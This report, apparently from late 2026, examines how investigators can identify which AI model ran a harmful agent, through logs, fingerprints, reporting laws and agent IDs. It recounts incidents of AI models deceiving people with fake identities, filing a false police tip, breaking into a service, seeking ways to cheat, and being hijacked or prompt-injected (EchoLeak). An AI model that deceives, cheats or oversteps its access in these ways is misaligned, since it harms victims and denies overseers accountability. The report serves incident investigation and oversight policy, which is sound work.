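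On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described "exploit_agent", a system that Google believes carried out the first cyberattack with no person involved at any stage. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the system combines several agents with "frontier and locally hosted language models" but does not name the models.

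The evidence in Otto's account is about the operators. The code had comments in Russian, including some in a configuration file that explained where to enter API keys. Google didn't name a group or a country, which is sensible, since people can choose the language of their comments to mislead investigators.

The place for API keys suggests that the operators may be able to use any commercial model they have a key for. If so, different attacks could run on different models, and there may be no single model behind exploit_agent.

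In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an agent whose operators don't need their own access to a model. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, explains that the agent looks for other people's AI services that are open to the internet and runs on those. Operators can also use stolen API keys. The owner of the service or key pays the bill, while the operators stay anonymous and avoid having their own accounts banned.

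Three parties can therefore be involved in a single action. Suppose a thief takes an API key from a dental practice and uses it to run an agent on Claude. The dental practice is the account holder, the thief is the operator, and Anthropic is the developer. Investigators using Anthropic's logs would identify the model correctly but trace the action to the dental practice rather than the thief. If the agent instead took over a university's server running Kimi, the university might have the only log.

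Symantec found the agent with a honeypot that imitated an unprotected AI service. The agent used the honeypot as its model instead of attacking it as a target, so it sent the honeypot its complete instructions. The honeypot didn't run the agent's tools, so the findings show what the operators designed but not what the agent achieved. The findings also can't show which model the agent usually used, because it was looking for any model it could use.

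The matplotlib case has a similar gap, because MJ Rathbun's operator kept switching models and nobody has publicly established which one wrote the post attacking Scott Shambaugh. An investigator could compare the agent's comments from just before and just after the post with samples from likely models. If both sets matched the same model, that model would be the best guess. Some doubt would remain, because OpenClaw might have used a fallback model for that one turn.

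### Incidents traced by whoever ran the model

Identification is easiest when the organisation that ran the agent reports the incident. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in its own tests had tried to deceive people on the open internet. ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) reports 19 related cases, including one in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 used false identities to win approval for malicious code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol was responsible for two others. The institute knew which model was involved in each case because it had set up the tests.

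The people affected were in a much weaker position. When they caught Mythos 5, it tried to continue under another new identity. They would have had to work out that the two accounts belonged to the same agent before they could start identifying the model.

Victims can depend entirely on the developer to identify the model. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They would have had little chance of identifying the model themselves, because a short message in a web form is too little text for a reliable test of writing style. If Anthropic hadn't kept and searched records of the session, the police would probably still regard the tip as ordinary spam.

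### Which evidence to trust most

The table ranks six kinds of evidence by how well each can identify the model behind a particular action.

| Rank | Evidence | What it can establish | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider's logs | The version that produced a response | Gaps or altered records; a hijacked account; a provider that never comes forward; a model that ran somewhere else |
| 2 | Operator's files | The requested model, the harness and the instructions | Deletion or editing; models listed but never used; a proxy that supplied a different model |
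| 3 | Signed records | Who made a statement, and that nobody has changed it since | The statement may name only a product, be false, or leave out the harmful action |
| 4 | Elicited fingerprints | The likely model, sometimes the exact version | Models missing from the list; unfamiliar instructions or harnesses; agents that avoid the trap |
| 5 | Passive fingerprints | The likely model or family, even from old text | A new harness or task; edited text; distilled or unlisted models |
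| 6 | Self-report | Whatever name the agent or operator gives | Models often give the wrong name, and anyone can lie |

This order assumes that each piece of evidence covers the action itself. A provider's log from the following week is weaker evidence than a good fingerprint of the abusive post, because the operator may have switched models in between. If the model runs on the operator's own machine, the operator's files rank first, since there is no outside provider.

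If a provider signed each response together with the model's version, an operator could no longer change the model's name in a saved copy without an investigator noticing, but could still delete the copy.

Elicited fingerprints rank above passive ones because the defender chooses what the agent must respond to. Pasquini and colleagues contrast their traps with the Unit 42 case, where investigators could read the attacker's logs. A defender who sees only the attacked system has to infer the model from the agent's requests and commands. The traps require the agent to give a model name, which is partly a self-report and so has the same weakness as the bottom row.

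Weak evidence is often enough to decide where to look next. The account names on DseWiki led researchers to the one company that could check. A classifier's label with a 53% chance of being right would justify asking A's provider to search its logs for a sentence from the abusive post, because a mistake would waste only some staff time. Publicly accusing the provider would require much stronger evidence.

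### Identity, cause and responsibility

Even if the logs are complete and everyone agrees on which model ran the agent, that model may not have caused the harm. Unit 42 established that DeepSeek ran an autonomous hacking agent, but none of that agent's attempts fully compromised its target. The confirmed damage, including the theft of data from three organisations, came from operations that the attacker carried out by hand.

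People sometimes agree on who developed the model but disagree about what it did. Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had gained "unauthorized access" to files on a government portal for health statistics. OpenAI accepted that its models had taken unintended actions but didn't specify them. Martin (2026) then used archived copies to show that the portal's own code had directed visitors to a version that required no login (*Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*). The agent may simply have followed the site's directions. Neither side has released the agent's logs, which would show whether it did that or got around a block.

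The set-up matters as well as the model. The UK AI Security Institute had removed the usual safeguards from Mythos 5 and acknowledged that, to some degree, "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour".

The Hugging Face break-in had several contributing causes of this kind. OpenAI had turned off safeguards for the tests, and says that the ones it uses in its products would have detected the activity as unsafe. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that a mistake had made impossible. OpenAI had also received a warning on 27 June, when staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test and advised that it didn't need to be stopped. These causes don't make the prototype's behaviour acceptable, but an explanation that names only the prototype is incomplete.

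Investigators can measure the model's contribution by recreating the situation in a sealed environment and changing one thing at a time. If model A, which was behind the incident, takes the harmful action in 30 of 100 runs and model B does so in 28, replacing A with B would have made little difference. If B does so only once, the choice of model mattered a great deal. Running A again with its usual safeguards would show how much their removal contributed. The harness, instructions and tools have to match the original, and someone must have kept the exact weights. OpenAI moved the prototype's weights to restricted storage after the break-in, so only OpenAI, or anyone it gives access, could run this test on the model that did most of the damage.

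A model's name may not show which people or companies are responsible for an incident. In the Hugging Face case, identifying the model was enough to find the responsible organisation, because OpenAI developed the models, ran them and set their tasks. In the example of the stolen API key, the thief remains unidentified even though the model's name leads to Anthropic and the bill leads to a dentist.

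## Records regulators can require

In the best-documented incidents of 2026, investigators could name the model because a company, or in one case a careless attacker, happened to keep the right files. Regulators could require such records. So far, the main laws on AI incidents mostly require developers to submit short reports about very serious harm, and those reports wouldn't identify the model behind most agents.

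### A record that would settle a case

Suppose an agent posts an abusive comment at 14:02:07. The website has the text, the account name and the time. The operator's harness logs the tool call that posted the comment, and the provider logs the model version that produced the call. An investigator who can match all three records can identify the model.

Matching a comment to a request in the provider's records is easiest if the harness stored the request identifier, a code that many APIs return with each response. Without it, the investigator must search by time or by text. If the provider answers 2,000 requests a second and the clocks might disagree by five seconds in either direction, 20,000 requests could be the right one. The text could narrow these down to one, but only if the provider kept it and nobody edited the comment before it was posted.

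*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes what companies should include in an incident report and what they should keep in case investigators ask for it. The table compares these proposals with the fields that would identify a model.

| Field | Question it answers | Ezell and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which weights produced the response? | Report it |
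| Provider's request identifier | Which log entry belongs to this action? | Not listed, though they include session identifiers |
| Time | Was the model running the agent at that moment? | Keep it |
| Account | Who might know the operator? | Keep an anonymised user identifier |
| Configuration | Would the same model have done this in another agent? | Report non-sensitive settings; keep prompts and records of changes |
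| Tool calls and results | Did the model request the harmful action, and did it work? | Report redacted extracts; keep full logs |

The differences arise because Ezell and colleagues want to explain why an incident happened, and they mostly take the agent's identity for granted. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email with hidden instructions extract private data. The product was known, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Logs of its reasoning might have shown which. Someone who starts from an abusive comment has to identify the agent first, and the request identifier and the account are more useful for that than the reasoning.

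The records also have to last long enough. Ezell and colleagues describe Anthropic's 2025 policy of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing unless the law required it. Under a 30-day rule, a provider that hadn't flagged MJ Rathbun's attack in February 2026 would have deleted its records of the attack by the end of March.

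Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases. A provider could also delete the text after 30 days but keep the version, request identifier, time and account for two years. At 500 bytes per request, a provider with a billion requests a day would need about 180 terabytes to store a year of these shorter records, which is little for a company that runs data centres. Once the text was deleted, nobody could search for it, so the operator's copy of the request identifier would be essential for finding a record.

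### Reporting laws in December 2026

California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. All three apply to "frontier developers", meaning companies or people who have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, for the most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
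| Status | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | In force; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Model providers |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Must the report name the model? | No | No | No | It must describe the model's involvement |
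| Must an operator tell a victim which model it used? | No | No | No | No |

The state deadlines shorten to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law's text, the state's reporting form has four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same four. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires only the first three in a developer's report. A developer could name the model in its statement but could comply without doing so.

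Few agent incidents would qualify in any case. The laws cover four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- tampering with or stealing a model's weights, if this leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

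MJ Rathbun's blog post and the false tip to the Philadelphia police fall far below these thresholds. Even the Hugging Face break-in could probably qualify only under the last category, and OpenAI could dispute that it does.

The EU AI Act covers more, requiring providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, gives the deadlines as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A provider that lacks some of the information at first must record that it is missing.

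The details come from a code of practice that companies can choose to sign. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what signatories must report, including the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis. Signatories then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies.

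A break-in like the one at Hugging Face fits the five-day category fairly well, but it is less clear whether the duty covers an unreleased prototype. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market. However, the European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory text, refers to incidents caused by a model's "development or use".

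### Developers and the people who run agents

All these reports come from the company that made the model. A business that runs an agent on Claude isn't a frontier developer, so the state laws don't require it to report anything. The word "deploy" in these laws can be misleading because it means making a model available to others.

In the EU Act, by contrast, a "deployer" is someone who uses an AI system in their work. If the system is high-risk, for example because it screens job applicants, deployers must report serious incidents and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months where they control them. But the Act's general logging rule doesn't specifically require logs to include the model's version, and most of these duties haven't started. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable, partly because technical standards were late. Orrick's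 *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. Even after those dates, a personal assistant that writes blog posts will usually not be high-risk.

If someone's agent damages a website, none of the four laws gives the website's owner a right to learn which model the agent ran on. The developer may have to report a very serious case to a government if it learns of it. Reports to the states are exempt from public records requests, and the annual summaries the states publish will contain only anonymised totals.

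New York and Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to file a statement naming contacts for government inquiries, and Illinois will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Police with a tip about suspicious activity could then find out which large developers to approach, but they would still need to give those developers a reason to search their logs.

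### What investigators can demand

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can order a company to hand over documents, answer written questions and give testimony, and can ask a court to enforce the order. CBS News (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the agency had used these powers to seek documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later in October that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

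The FTC is using its general authority over unfair or deceptive practices, so it didn't have to wait for an incident that meets a state's definition. It could in principle demand the log entry for a single harmful action, but it can't obtain a log that the company deleted before the demand arrived. If it doesn't know which company to ask, as in an incident like the matplotlib case, it would have to send demands to every likely provider.

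The EU's AI Office has similar powers over model providers. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes requests for information, access to models and recalls, which the office has been able to use since 2 August 2026. According to Orrick, the July amendments also clarified the office's inspection powers and gave it sole charge of AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model. That would include Claude Code running on Claude. National authorities generally supervise agents that start-ups build on Claude, so one investigation could need records from both the EU and national levels.

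Private victims don't have these powers. In the US they can sue an unknown defendant and ask the court to order a company to identify the account holder, but this takes money and a good guess about which company has the record.

### Identifiers, registries and customer checks

Investigators would need to demand fewer records if agents had IDs. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each instance its own ID, so that two agents running on the same model would have different ones. It recommends limited experiments in settings where agents can do a lot of damage, such as those where they can move money or contact people. A payment service could accept agents without IDs but limit how many requests they make.

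*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) develops the idea and leaves several choices open, including what an ID should contain, when it should link to the user, and whether there should be a registry. These choices determine whether an ID helps identify a model. An ID that contains only an account number leads to the operator, who may have since switched models.

Newer proposals attach different things:

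| Proposal | What it links | Who could look it up | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance ID | One running agent to an identifier, and perhaps to its user | Sites the agent visits; possibly only a court for the user's name | Companies that supply agents, and sites that check IDs |
| AICID | An AI scientist to its base model, version and human operator | Anyone | The registry and academic publishers |
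| BAID | An agent's program to its operator's biometric identity | Services that check the proof | Operators, who have to produce the proofs |
| Workload credential | A running program to an organisation | Services that accept the credential | The organisation |
| Customer check | An API account to a verified person or company | The provider, and investigators with legal powers | Providers, and their customers through higher prices |

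*AICID* (2026) comes closest to naming the model. Its prototype gives each AI contributor to research a permanent number and a public page, and a journal could save a copy of the contributor's record when it receives a paper. The copy would show which model the operator declared on that date, but the minimum record doesn't include proof that this model did the work.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes BAID, a system that treats an agent's program as its identity and uses cryptography to show that nobody has replaced the code. If the program gets its decisions from a remote API, however, this proof doesn't show which model weights produced them.

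Much of the practical work on standards concerns who may use which service. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the technology, explains that standards groups mostly treat agents as temporary software and link each one cryptographically to the person or organisation it acts for. The US standards agency NIST published a concept paper in February 2026 on how organisations should identify and authorise agents and log their actions. This should help a company find out which of its own agents deleted a file. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that existing protocols and products still leave a gap in legal attribution.

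A provider could close part of the gap by issuing a signed receipt containing the model version, the request identifier and a short code computed from the tool call. The harness would pass the receipt to the website along with the action. The receipt would show the website which model was used without identifying the customer, and the website could give it to investigators later. Without the code, a dishonest operator could attach a receipt from one model to an action by another. Signed web requests, which already identify some agent products, could carry the receipt, but providers and harnesses would both have to support these receipts.

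Customer checks require the provider to verify who opens an account. They would help with an ordinary abusive operator but would do little about a stolen API key, because the check would lead to the key's owner, the dental practice in the earlier example. They would also miss the customers of resellers, such as the shadow APIs, if the provider checked only its direct customers.

### Objections

Privacy is the most serious objection to keeping full logs, because an agent's transcript can include its user's emails, medical questions and passwords. Ezell and colleagues accept that privacy rules and confidentiality agreements can prevent companies from keeping or sharing logs. The short record partly addresses this objection because it names the model without storing any text. It still shows when each account was active, so access should require a legal order or the customer's consent. IDs carry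 a similar risk, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use them to target particular agents and their users.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding a model's name. Developers announce most of their models, and a version number reveals nothing about how a model works. Detailed configurations and unreleased models, like the OpenAI prototype, are more sensitive. The state laws already let developers redact trade secrets from published documents but require them to keep the unredacted information for five years. Regulators could treat incident records the same way, with the full version going only to investigators.

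Small operators such as hobbyists can't be expected to run a compliance department, but OpenClaw already writes logs to the user's machine, and its developers could add the request identifier by default. Regulators could divide the cost among large developers, as New York and Illinois do with the cost of running their laws. The records may still not be worth the money. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting information about incidents doesn't reduce risk by itself, and that methods for analysing it are still at an early stage.

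Self-hosted models are the hardest to identify, because no provider keeps a log. The software that runs the model could record a hash of the weights, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash would distinguish even a fine-tuned copy from the original, but the operator could edit or delete the record. If the operator rents a server, the cloud company has a record of the customer, but not necessarily of the model.

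Sites can still limit what unidentified agents may do, as *IDs for AI Systems* suggests for payments, but this protects the site without identifying the model. Required records would therefore work best on companies and ordinary users who don't plan to hide. These groups caused several of the worst-documented problems of 2026, including the false police tip. Records would work badly on attackers like the one Unit 42 described, who could be identified mainly because of a mistake.

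### A statistical return

None of these incident records would show how common each model is among agents. For that, governments could use a statistical return, a form on which companies regularly report figures under a common definition. Providers and routers already count tokens for billing, so the main difficulty is agreeing on what counts as an agent.

One workable definition of an "agent request" is a request whose transcript already contains at least three tool results. The harness sends the transcript with each request, so a provider can count the tool results without linking requests into sessions. An agent that makes ten tool calls, one at a time, sends 11 requests, and the last eight would count. A chatbot that searches the web once would send no agent requests.

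The provider can use the same rule to estimate the number of runs. Each run reaches its third tool result only once, and the order of the transcript shows when this happens, so the provider can count only those requests. The estimate would be wrong for harnesses that delete old results to save space, and it would miss harnesses that run commands from ordinary text. Companies could measure both errors on their own products, where they know which requests belong to the same run.

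Every quarter, each large provider and router would report five figures for each model version: agent requests, runs, tokens, spending and paying accounts. Publishing all five would avoid most arguments about which measure of share is correct. Companies that only use agents would not have to report anything. To protect customers' confidentiality, the statistics office could combine the figures for versions that only a few accounts use.

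A regulator that collects counts from both providers and routers would have to avoid counting the same request twice. Suppose providers report 800 million agent requests for model A. Routers report 260 million, of which they sent 200 million to those same providers. Adding the two figures gives 1,060 million, but this counts 200 million requests twice, so the correct total is 860 million. Routers would therefore have to state where they sent each model's requests.

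Regulators might be able to run a trial under existing law. The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois must contain whatever information the regulator requires, but a court might not interpret that to include usage figures, and the statements cover only large frontier developers. The FTC can order companies to file special reports for a general study even when it doesn't suspect them of anything, so it could include routers and companies that host open-weight models.

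The returns would still miss agents run on private machines. If the returns covered 80% of agent activity and model A had 40% of the reported total, its overall share could be anywhere from 32% to 52%. This range is wide but far narrower than the one OpenRouter's figures allow. A survey of people who run their own models could narrow it further.
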